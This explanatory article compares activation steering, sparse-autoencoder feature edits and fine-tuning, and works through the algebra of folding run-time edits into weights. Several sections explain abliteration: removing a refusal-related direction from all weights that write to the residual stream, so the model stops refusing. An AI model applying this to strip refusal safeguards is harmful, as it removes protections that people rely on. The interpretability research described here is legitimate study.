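# Training-free and fine-tuning interventions on language models: what each can change, what else it alters, and whether it can be undone

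## What do activation edits and fine-tuning change inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Training on a very large body of text produces the model's weights, a fixed set of numbers, with billions of them in any model of useful size. People often want to change how a trained model behaves, for example to make its style more formal, reduce the number of references it invents, or change which requests it refuses. They can alter the weights, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data. Or they can leave the weights alone and alter the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it runs.

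Methods that don't use gradient training are called "training-free", and most of the well-known ones edit activations. But how a change is computed doesn't determine where it is stored. Abliteration, for example, uses simple averaging to find a refusal-related direction, then permanently edits the weights with linear algebra to remove it. Conversely, gradient training can produce a vector that acts only at run time.

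### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, so that the vector at "it" can gain information about the noun "it" stands for. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each token's vector separately, using two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function in between.

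For editing, what matters most is how the blocks combine. A block does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running total the residual stream. For one token, after layer $\ell$, it is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

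where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the blocks so far. After the last layer, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) lays out the path, a final "unembedding" step turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

The residual stream does no processing itself. Whatever one block writes into it stays there until another block writes something that cancels it. Adding a vector partway through the model is therefore the same operation the blocks perform, and every later block reads the result. Elhage and colleagues note that the stream's individual coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that read from or write to it to match, and get the same model. So if the stream represents meaning in any simple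 way, it does so with directions.

Many neurons have to share the residual stream's dimensions. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, and a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are about 100 upstream neurons for every dimension.

The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that tries to reverse-engineer such models, treats this step as close to a change of scale for any given input, so the stream can still be treated as a sum. Because of the rescaling, though, the same added vector has less effect where the stream's vector is already long, which is one reason an edit's strength needs tuning.

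A language model uses the same weights for every prompt and computes new activations on each run. A hook is code that reads or changes those activations during the run. It leaves the weights unchanged, so removing it restores the original model for the next run.

### Adding a vector to the stream

The simplest activation edit adds one fixed vector to a model's activations. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) build this vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the prompts to the same number of tokens, run the model on each, record the residual stream at one chosen layer, and subtract one recording from the other. The subtraction removes whatever the two runs have in common and, ideally, leaves the difference between loving and hating. They then multiply the result by a coefficient and add it to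 the residual stream at the same layer while the model processes the user's prompt. They call this method activation addition.

One pair of prompts is a noisy basis, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in spelling and frequency as well as in sentiment. The usual remedy is to collect many examples with the behaviour and many without it, and take the difference between the two mean activations:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{behaviour present}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{behaviour absent})$$

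$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is a difference-of-means steering vector, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. A negative $\alpha$ steers in the opposite direction. The procedure uses only forward passes and subtraction, so it needs no loss function or gradients.

Activation edits can have a large effect on what a model writes. Turner and colleagues made a "weddings" vector for GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. When they applied it at the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. However, this was an easy target on an old model, and counting wedding words doesn't measure the quality of the text.

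The addition can also change the model's activations along directions other than $v$. Suppose a later block is sensitive to some direction $u$. Before the edit it receives $u \cdot h$, and after the edit it receives $u \cdot h + \alpha\,(u \cdot v)$. If $u$ and $v$ are at right angles, the last term is zero and the value along $u$ is unchanged at the point of the edit. Otherwise, the value shifts in proportion to $\alpha$. The shift doesn't depend on the token, which is why Turner and colleagues describe steering vectors as acting like "virtual bias terms" (a bias is a constant that a network adds regardless of input).

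### How linear are a model's concepts?

The usual explanation for why these interventions work is the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, projecting an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction makes the concept more prominent in the model's behavior. In the strong form of the hypothesis, every activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions, while in the weak form only some concepts correspond to directions.

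*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims within the linear representation hypothesis: that the model stores concepts as directions, and that a linear operation downstream can recover them. Steering depends on both, because adding a direction would change nothing if no later block used it. The paper also proves that even when both claims hold, the number of concepts a layer can store may grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

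A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another. A model that stores more concepts than that has to use directions that are almost perpendicular, an arrangement known as superposition. The overlap $u \cdot v$ from the last section is then small but seldom zero. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large models a hypothesis, and note that some of the evidence for it has other possible explanations.

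The strong form has definite counterexamples. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes models that place the days of the week, and the months, around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction can represent "day of the week". The review also reports a reply from Chris Olah of Anthropic, who argued that such features are still linear in the mathematical sense and that existing tools need only a small change to find them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) also distinguishes "multi-dimensional" from "non-linear". Even so, adding one fixed steering vector can't turn each day into the next, because that takes a rotation and the vector shifts every point on the circle in the same direction.

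Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering deserves a place beside fine-tuning and prompting as a way of adapting a model. They likewise assume only enough approximate linear structure, at the place where one intervenes, to make the result predictable. This seems right, and it also limits what successful steering proves. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that pushes a model towards refusing requests but may be only part of how the model represents refusal.

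### Editing one feature of a sparse autoencoder

A difference-of-means vector requires someone to name the behaviour first and gather examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, and people work out afterwards what the directions stand for. Training an SAE takes gradient descent and, on a large model, a lot of computing, so an edit that uses one is "training-free" only if someone has already trained the SAE.

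Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. In slightly simplified notation, the encoder gives each feature $i$ a strength

$$f_i(h) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot h + c_i)$$

and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here $w_i$ and $c_i$ are the encoder's learned parameters for feature $i$, $b$ is a constant vector, and $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. Training minimises the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$ plus a penalty on the feature strengths. The penalty drives most strengths to exactly zero.

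Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 of these were active, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones. The reconstruction error, $e = h - \hat h$, can therefore account for up to 35% of the variance, and nobody has labelled what is in it. Feeding $\hat h$ back into the model would remove all of this error in addition to making the intended edit.

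The standard edit therefore keeps the error. One sets feature $i$ to a chosen value $s$, rebuilds the activation, and adds $e$ back. Every term except the chosen feature cancels:

$$h' = \hat h + (s - f_i)\,d_i + e = h + (s - f_i)\,d_i$$

So this operation, known as clamping, shifts the stream along one decoder direction. It differs from plain steering only in that the size of the shift depends on how active the feature already was. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, compares clamping with the simpler method of adding a fixed multiple of $d_i$ to the stream. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) uses the simpler method and scales $d_i$ by the feature's largest recorded activation. The resulting vector is constant, so one can compute it in advance and does not have to run the SAE alongside the model.

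In the best-known demonstration, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) clamped one feature from the largest dictionary to ten times its maximum observed value. The feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and several other languages, and to images of it. With the feature clamped, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. If $m$ is the maximum observed value, the clamp added $10m\,d_i$ at tokens where the feature was inactive and $9m\,d_i$ at tokens where it was already at full strength, so the edit was very nearly a constant steering vector.

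*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a small replication, reproduced the same basic mechanics. Amplifying a coffee feature changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, and a negative coefficient suppressed coffee. The quality of the result varied with the feature, the layer and the coefficient. The replication's edit rule is also called clamping, but unlike the one above, it adds a multiple of the feature's current strength to the feature. A feature at zero would therefore stay at zero, whereas the Golden Gate setting switches the feature on everywhere.

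The dictionaries also have faults. In the 34-million-feature SAE, about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half their features. They also describe "absorption", in which a general feature fails to fire because a narrower one has taken over part of its direction. For example, a feature for words starting with S does not fire on "short". A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is therefore someone's summary of where a feature fires, and turning that feature off may leave other traces of the concept in place.

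### Fine-tuning: changing the weights by gradient descent

Fine-tuning starts from the outputs. One writes down a loss, a number that is lower when the model does what one wants, and computes its gradient, which gives the direction in which to nudge each weight to raise the loss fastest. Then one takes a small step the opposite way,

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla_W L$$

with $\eta$ for the step size, and repeats this over many batches of data. Nobody picks a layer or a concept. The internal change is whatever the gradient happens to find, and it affects the activations on every later prompt, related to the training data or not.

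Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example texts, usually prompts with good answers. The loss is the negative natural log of the probability the model gives each correct next token, averaged over the answer. If the model gives a correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is about 0.69, and at 0.9 it is about 0.11.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers instead of giving it examples to copy. Each answer is scored, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second network, a reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual objective also subtracts a penalty when the new model's probabilities move far from the old model's, because a model trained on the reward alone tends to produce odd text that scores well. Ostermann and colleagues describe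 two newer variants, DPO (direct preference optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), as doing without a reward model. This is true of DPO, which trains directly on the preference pairs. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and still needs scores for them, though these can come from a simple check, such as whether a sum is correct.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move, which is expensive for a large model and produces a complete new copy to store. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original matrix $W$ and learns a correction:

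$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. With rank 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as $W$. Gradient updates change only $B$ and $A$. One can store $B$ and $A$ in a small separate file or permanently add their product $BA$ to $W$.

The adapted matrix maps an incoming activation $x$ to $Wx + B(Ax)$. The product $Ax$ is sixteen numbers that depend on the current token, and $B$ turns them into a shift in the output. A steering vector adds the same shift every time, while even this small LoRA can add a different one for each input, though each matrix's shifts are limited to combinations of sixteen directions. Ostermann and colleagues compare fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape and steering to deflecting one path through it. The comparison fits full fine-tuning better than LoRA, which lies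 somewhere between full fine-tuning and steering.

### Measuring what changed

Comparing these methods takes at least four kinds of measurement, because a single one is easy to satisfy by accident.

A target-behaviour score measures whether the intended change happened, for example by the share of continuations that mention weddings or by a classifier's rating of toxicity. The score alone can't show that an intervention has gone too far, because a model that repeated "wedding" endlessly would get a perfect score on the first measure.

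Coherence is whether the output is still sensible text. A common proxy is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Lower perplexity generally means more fluent text, although repetitive text can also score well. Coherence should be reported alongside the target score because an intervention can improve the target score while making the text less fluent, as happened in Turner and colleagues' toxicity experiment. On OPT, an open model from Meta, steering cut toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised the disfluency measure from 8.9 to 13.8. On the newer LLaMA-3, both changes were much smaller, with toxicity falling from 0.114 to 0.108 and disfluency rising from 6.3 to 6.7.

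Researchers use general-knowledge tests to check whether an edit damaged abilities it was supposed to leave alone. The most common is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Turner and colleagues used an older test, in which the model fills in the missing word in about 30,000 factual sentences. Neither test includes long conversations, for example, so both can miss a decline there.

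KL divergence compares two models' probabilities directly. For one position in a text, with $P$ for the original model and $Q$ for the edited one,

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens, and one then averages over many positions. It is zero only if the two models agree exactly. Suppose just two tokens are possible, the original gives them 0.5 each, and the edited model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is about 0.51. With the roles swapped it is about 0.37, so two studies that put the models in a different order have figures one cannot compare. The choice of prompts matters at least as much. On prompts that call for the target behaviour a large divergence may be the whole purpose of the edit, and it is on unrelated prompts that one wants to see a value near zero.

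## Where is the boundary between them, and where does abliteration sit?

The table below classifies methods by how they compute a change and where they store it. A single scale from training-free methods to fine-tuning would place abliteration next to activation addition, even though only abliteration changes the weights.

| | Stored at run time (a hook or add-on) | Stored in the weights |
|---|---|---|
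| **Computed without gradient training** | Activation addition and difference-of-means vectors; directional ablation by hook; SAE edits, if an SAE already exists | Abliteration; task arithmetic; closed-form fact editing (in part) |
| **Computed with gradient training** | Trained steering vectors; ReFT; LoRA kept as a separate file | Full fine-tuning; LoRA merged into the weights |

A trained steering vector works like the vectors in the last section, except that gradient descent on a loss sets its values. ReFT (representation fine-tuning) also trains a run-time edit, but one that varies with the activation $h$. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this edit as a low-rank linear function of $h$. LoRA appears twice because its correction $BA$ can be stored in two ways, which give the same outputs apart from rounding.

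Two entries in the top right cell depend on earlier training. Task arithmetic subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and adds the difference to a model, or subtracts it to weaken the behaviour. The arithmetic needs no gradients, but the fine-tuning has to be done first, just as an SAE has to be trained before its features can be edited. Closed-form fact editing changes a single stored fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, by solving an equation for a small change to an MLP matrix. In ROME, the best-known version, gradient descent first finds the vector that the matrix should output, and the formula then gives the change to the matrix. Abliteration fits the cell best because, given a trained model, it needs only averaging and matrix multiplication.

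### A constant shift is a bias

The columns of the table are less separate than they look, because some run-time edits have an exact copy in the weights. The simplest case is a hook that adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream after a given layer, at every token. The last block to write to the stream in that layer is the MLP, whose output matrix computes $Wz + b$ from the block's internal activations $z$. Then

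$$(Wz + b) + \alpha v = Wz + (b + \alpha v)$$

One can therefore delete the hook, replace $b$ with $b + \alpha v$, and get the same stream for every possible prompt. (Some models normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream, and there the new bias has to come after the normalisation.)

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this to put several methods into one formula. If $h_i$ is the input to a linear layer and $h_{i+1}$ its output, then

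$$h_{i+1} = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h_i + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength of the change. Steering changes only the bias, LoRA changes only the matrix and does so with a low-rank $\Delta W$, and ordinary fine-tuning of a layer can change both. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of the last section, a steering vector is just 4,096 numbers, 1/32 as many as the rank-16 LoRA.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this by stating that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". That is true if "weights" means the matrix alone. A matrix $W'$ that absorbed the shift would have to satisfy $W'z = Wz + \alpha v$ for every $z$, but at $z = 0$ the left side is zero and the right side is $\alpha v$.

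The answer depends on whether the model has bias terms in the matrices that write to the residual stream. GPT-2 does, and a vector added at every token could be folded into them without adding parameters. The Llama, Qwen and SOLAR models that Glass and colleagues edit do not. Neither do the Gemma and Qwen models in Xu and colleagues' experiments, so the $b$ in their formula is zero at those places and $\Delta b$ is a new parameter. A bias can be added to such a model, but the saved file then contains a parameter that the published architecture lacks, and the software that loads it has to support that parameter.

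There are also ways around a missing bias. Each token looks up one row of the embedding table, so adding $v$ to every row shifts every token's starting vector by exactly $v$. This reproduces a hook at the very start of the model, though not one halfway up, because the early layers would now read the shift as well. Further up, a matrix can imitate a constant if its inputs have something constant in them. If $u \cdot z = c$ at every token for some direction $u$ and some nonzero number $c$, then

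$$\left(W + \frac{\alpha}{c}\,v u^\top\right) z = Wz + \alpha v$$

Real activations at best nearly meet this condition, so the copy is approximate. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) put the constant part of one of their edits into the MLP's output matrix instead of a bias.

### A projection folds into the matrices that write

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along one direction. With $d$ as a vector of length one,

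$$h' = h - d\,(d^\top h)$$

The number $d^\top h$ measures how far $h$ points along $d$. Unlike a constant shift, the edit removes more from some tokens than from others, and it leaves a token alone if its activation has no component along $d$. For the output of a single matrix, $h = Wt$, one can move the brackets:

$$Wt - d\,(d^\top W t) = (W - d d^\top W)\,t$$

So the new matrix is $W' = W - d d^\top W$, and no bias is needed. A two-dimensional case shows both routes. Take

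$$d = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad t = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

At run time, the matrix produces $Wt = (1, 2)$. Its component along $d$ is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.2$. The hook subtracts $2.2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76)$ and leaves $(-0.32, 0.24)$.

For the weight edit, one computes the new matrix once:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.96\\0.48&1.28\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.96\\-0.48&0.72\end{pmatrix}$$

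Multiplying by $t$ gives $(0.64 - 0.96,\; -0.48 + 0.72) = (-0.32, 0.24)$, as before. The two routes also agree on other inputs. For $t = (2, 1)$, the component along $d$ is 2.8 instead of 2.2, and both give $(0.32, -0.24)$. Both columns of $W'$ are multiples of $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $d$, so no input can make this matrix write along $d$.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, apply the edit to all the weights that write to the residual stream: the embedding tables, the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks, and any output biases. They show that this is equivalent to a hook that projects out $d$ after every block and at every token. If the stream has no component along $d$ when it reaches a block, the block reads the same input in both versions of the model and does the same computation up to its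 output matrix. The hook then removes any component along $d$ that the block adds, while the edited weights never write one. Either way, the stream reaches the next block without a component along $d$, and the same reasoning applies there.

This argument needs the projection to act everywhere. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) notes that after a projection at only one layer, later layers can write the component back, so it takes a direction from one layer and projects it out at all 80 layers of the model under study. As a control, it also projects out a random direction. Removing that one direction is a small algebraic change, and it left the behaviour of interest in place, but it still changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one half of the test and 44 of 50 in the other.

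When only one component is edited, an exact formula for the change in its output doesn't give an exact formula for the change in the model's behaviour. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) considers the edit $W(I - uu^\top)$, which removes a direction $u$ from a matrix's input rather than from its output. For an input $a$, this subtracts exactly $(Wu)(u^\top a)$ from the matrix's output. But later components then receive a different residual stream, so it is only an assumption that the rest of the model behaves as before.

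When a direction $d$ is only partly removed, the effect of a hook depends on where it acts. Glass and colleagues use a partial weight edit, $W' = W - a\,dd^\top W$ with $a$ between 0 and 1, and an amplifying version with a plus sign. At $a = 0.5$, each edited matrix writes half as much along $d$ as it would have from the same input. A hook that halved the running stream's component along $d$ after every layer would halve the first layer's contribution again at each step, leaving an eighth of it after three layers. To match the weight edit, the hook has to act on each block's output before that output joins the stream. With full removal, either hook matches the weight edit, because projecting twice does the same as projecting once.

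### What abliteration has in common with a LoRA

Abliteration is the weight form of directional ablation with $d$ set to a refusal-related direction, which Arditi and colleagues find by a difference of means. Although the edit needs no gradient training, it has the shape of a LoRA. The change to each matrix is

$$\Delta W = -d\,(d^\top W)$$

which is a column times a row, or a rank-one matrix. In LoRA's notation, $B = -d$ and $A = d^\top W$. In the example above, $A$ is the row $(0.6, 1.6)$, and multiplying it by $t = (1, 1)$ gives 2.2, the amount of $d$ to take away. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes a rank-one LoRA as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. That fits abliteration too. Someone who received only the matrices $B$ and $A$ could not tell from their shape whether gradient descent or subtraction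 had produced them, although the numbers might give it away, since in abliteration $A$ has to equal $d^\top W$.

The algebra is not specific to refusal. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) gives the same equations in a study of personality traits, and Glass and colleagues use the amplifying version to make answers shorter. The edit removes a direction that is labelled "refusal" after the examples used to find it, along with anything else the model used that direction for.

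Other work turns different run-time directions into weight edits. *Steer2Edit* (2026) uses difference-of-means steering vectors to edit individual components of the weights, matching each component with the vector from its own layer and block. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a paper on erasing knowledge, starts from learned features, each a pattern over a small set of MLP neurons. Multiplying a pattern by the MLP's input weights gives the residual-stream direction those neurons read from, and multiplying it by the output weights gives the direction they write to. These directions can then guide a weight edit, so SAE-style features don't require run-time hooks either.

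### Why zero may be the wrong target

Directional ablation sets the component along $d$ to zero, but nothing in a model's training guarantees that zero means "absent". Suppose the component averages 8 on requests the model refuses and 5 on requests it answers. The difference of the two means points along $d$, but ablation sets the component to 0 on every activation, a value typical of neither group. Setting it to 5 would be a more natural way to remove the behaviour.

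Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, make this argument in general form. A linear function has no constant term and an affine function may have one, and they argue that the strength of a behaviour is an affine function of the activation. It has to be measured from some reference point, and the origin is a poor choice because typical activations are often far from it. They take the mean activation without the behaviour, $r^-$, as the reference, and the difference of means, $r = r^+ - r^-$, as the direction. Their edit is

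$$h' = h - \text{proj}_r(h) + \text{proj}_r(r^-) + \alpha r$$

where $\text{proj}_r$ gives the part of a vector along $r$. The first two terms on the right are directional ablation. The third puts the average component back, and the last adds a chosen amount of the behaviour. At $\alpha = 0$ the edited activations have the same mean as examples without the behaviour, and at $\alpha = 1$ the same mean as examples with it. In the made-up case above, these settings give components of 5 and 8.

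Marshall and colleagues tested the corrected edit on ten models and found the clearest difference in a language model based on RWKV, a recurrent architecture rather than a transformer. On that model, plain directional ablation produced strings of digits and fragments of words, while the corrected edit produced readable text. They examined the activations and concluded that plain ablation was a much stronger intervention there than in Llama 2. This was a single failure on an unusual architecture, and Arditi and colleagues had already used plain ablation on 13 chat models, so setting the component along the direction to zero apparently keeps activations close enough to normal in many transformers. Whether it will do so in a given model can't be known in advance without checking where that model's activations lie.

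Xu and colleagues offer a broader version of the explanation. They assume that training concentrates activations in a limited region, and that later layers handle an activation less reliably the further an edit pushes it out of that region. Their curves for text quality fit this assumption well, but a good fit can't show that such a region exists.

### Which hooks fold into the weights

Both equivalences are cases of one rule. A hook on the output of a linear layer can disappear into that layer if it does the same affine thing at every token:

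$$h' = Mh + c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W_{\text{new}} = MW, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = Mb + c$$

For a steering vector, $M$ is the identity matrix and $c = \alpha v$. For a projection, $M = I - dd^\top$ and $c = 0$. The edit from Marshall and colleagues has the same $M$ as the projection but a nonzero $c$, so writing it into the weights requires a bias term, as it does for a steering vector.

A gated hook doesn't fit this rule. If it adds $v$ only when the activation's component along some direction passes a threshold, the edit jumps from zero to $v$ at that threshold, and no matrix and bias can produce such a jump. Clamping an SAE feature doesn't fit either, because the shift is $(s - f_i)\,d_i$ and $f_i$ contains a $\max(0, \cdot)$, whose bend at zero is also beyond a matrix and bias. The simpler SAE edit, which adds a fixed multiple of $d_i$, is a constant shift and does fold. New neurons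 could compute a gate, but that would add to the network rather than fold the edit into its existing matrices.

A steering vector must also be added at every token to be equivalent to a bias, because the model's weights are the same at every position. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains steering vectors for "prompt-only" interventions, which act on the prompt's tokens and stop when the model starts to write its answer. A bias can't reproduce this because it would go on acting throughout the answer. Nor can it reproduce Turner and colleagues' original activation addition, which acts while the model processes the user's prompt. The equivalence applies to later versions that add the vector at every token.

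Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, extend the useful part of the class that folds. A fixed vector pushes every activation the same way, including those that are already where one wants them. Methods that adapt the push to the activation usually have to compute it again at every token. Zhu and Khalili's way out is to score a concept with a quadratic function,

$$f(x) = x^\top W_p x + w_p^\top x + b_p$$

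and to push each activation $x$ along the function's gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. (This is a gradient with respect to the activation and involves no training of the model.) The gradient of a quadratic is affine:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,(2W_p x + w_p) = (I + 2\alpha W_p)\,x + \alpha w_p$$

The edit therefore adapts to each activation but can still be folded into the weights in advance. They also prove that an edit that follows the gradient of a smooth score is affine, and so can be folded in this way, only when the score is a polynomial of degree two or less. The theorem covers only edits of this form. A rotation, such as the one that would move each day of the week to the next around its circle, is linear and can also be folded into the weights, but it isn't the gradient of any score.

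The adaptive part seems to matter. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the quadratic method scored 20.43% with Llama-2-7B on a combined measure of truth and informativeness, compared with 18.82% for a difference of means. When Zhu and Khalili replaced the adaptive push with its average over the training examples, a constant vector, the score fell to 13.47%. The gains were smaller elsewhere, and on general-knowledge questions the methods scored nearly the same.

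*WAQS* is also hard to place in the table. Zhu and Khalili call their approach training-free because the language model gets no gradient updates. In the main version, though, they train the quadratic score as a classifier, which counts as training the intervention under the definition used here. A second version computes the score from the means and covariances of the two groups of activations and would qualify as training-free. Since $\alpha w_p$ is a constant, the folded model needs a bias wherever $w_p$ isn't zero.

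The rule has one large exception, which Zhu and Khalili acknowledge. The rule applies to the output of a linear layer, but the residual stream is a sum, most of which comes from earlier layers along the skip path, the connection that carries the stream past each block. This path has no weights for $M$ to fold into. Adding a constant is still easy, because adding it to one term of a sum adds it to the whole. A projection can also be folded in, because it can be applied separately to every matrix that writes to the stream, and repeating it changes nothing. A general $M$ at one layer has neither property, so it has to remain a hook.

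Adila and colleagues show how fine-tuning a block's weights differs from training a linear edit to its output. A block computes $x + W_2F(x)$, where $x$ arrives by the skip path and $F(x)$ stands for the block's internal features. Changing $W_2$ can reweight the features but leaves $x$ as it is. A linear edit after the block multiplies the whole sum, so it changes $x$ and the features together. In one dimension, with $F(x) = \max(0, x)$ and $W_2 = 1$, changing $W_2$ can produce $x + aF(x)$ and the linear edit can produce $bx + bF(x)$, where $a$ and $b$ can be any numbers. Neither can produce $2x + F(x)$. The two methods can make some of the same changes, but each can also make changes the other can't. How closely trained edits approximate fine-tuning in practice has to be tested separately.

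### From a prompt to a vector to a weight matrix

A prompt might seem to be a different sort of thing altogether, since it changes neither weights nor activations directly. But an instruction at the start of a prompt affects later tokens only through the attention blocks, which carry information forward from it. Let $a$ be an attention block's output at some token when the instruction is missing, and let $\delta$ be the difference the instruction would have made. Mazzawi and colleagues start from an earlier result that a rank-one change to the next matrix can supply exactly this difference:

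$$\left(W + \frac{W\delta\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}\right)a = Wa + W\delta = W(a + \delta)$$

With a matching change to the block's output bias, the block then behaves as though the instruction were present. But $a$ and $\delta$ change from token to token, so each token needs a new weight edit, and this saves no work.

Mazzawi and colleagues look for a single vector and a single matrix that can be stored and that best approximate the instruction's effect across many examples. The vector that minimises the squared error is the mean of all the $\delta$'s, which is a difference-of-means steering vector computed from runs with and without the instruction. The mean is the constant that replaces a varying effect with the smallest squared error, which is a better reason for averaging than noise reduction. The matrix comes from a least-squares problem whose exact solution is a sum of rank-one terms followed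 by a correction for how the inputs overlap.

They tested this on a Gemma 3 model with one billion weights. After ten examples, the edited model added or multiplied lists of numbers without an instruction and got every answer right, as the original did with the instruction. Accuracy on French-to-English word translation fell from 97.4% with the instruction to 92.7% with the edit, and accuracy on naming a country's capital fell from 79.0% to 47.6%. How much of the instruction's effect survives the averaging evidently depends on the task. Addition is the same operation every time, while the right capital is different for every country. The model has to know the capitals already, though, whether it is given the instruction or the edit.

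The procedure is hard to place on the axis of computation. It belongs in the top row of the table because each step solves a least-squares problem rather than following a gradient, but it resembles training in that it goes through the data in batches, has a setting called the learning rate, and reduces an error step by step. The row depends on the algorithm, not on whether the method fits data, since even a difference of means fits a constant to examples.

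A weight update can also be converted into an activation shift. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) first finds a weight update $\Delta W$, then works out how it changes a layer's output and applies that change as a shift shared by all token positions, leaving the original weights untouched. Accuracy was nearly identical with the shift and with the weight update. A shared shift can't equal $\Delta W\,x$ for every input $x$ unless $\Delta W$ is zero, so the shift only approximates the update, though closely enough for the tasks tested. This suggests that much of what those weight updates contributed was roughly constant.

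### Is steering a kind of adaptation of its own?

Ostermann and colleagues draw the boundary by where a method intervenes. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations. They conclude that steering is a distinct way of adapting a model and support this with ratings on eight criteria. In the table below, "+" means that studies commonly demonstrate the property, "−" that they regularly report a limitation or drawback, and "0" that the evidence is mixed or thin. Adapters are small trained modules inserted between layers, soft prompts are trained vectors placed before the input, and RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

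| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning, RLHF | Adapters | Soft prompts | LoRA | Difference vectors | Trained activation edits | SAE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (stable within the intended domain) | 0 | + | + | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalisation (carries over to new settings) | 0 | + | + | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity (leaves other behaviour alone) | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + | + |
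| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Composability (several changes combine well) | + | − | + | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | + | − | − | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + | + | + | + |

Ostermann and colleagues collected the ratings from the literature without running new experiments, and they call them "indicative rather than definitive". At face value, the ratings in the three steering columns differ from those for full fine-tuning. The question is whether this is because the steering methods act on activations.

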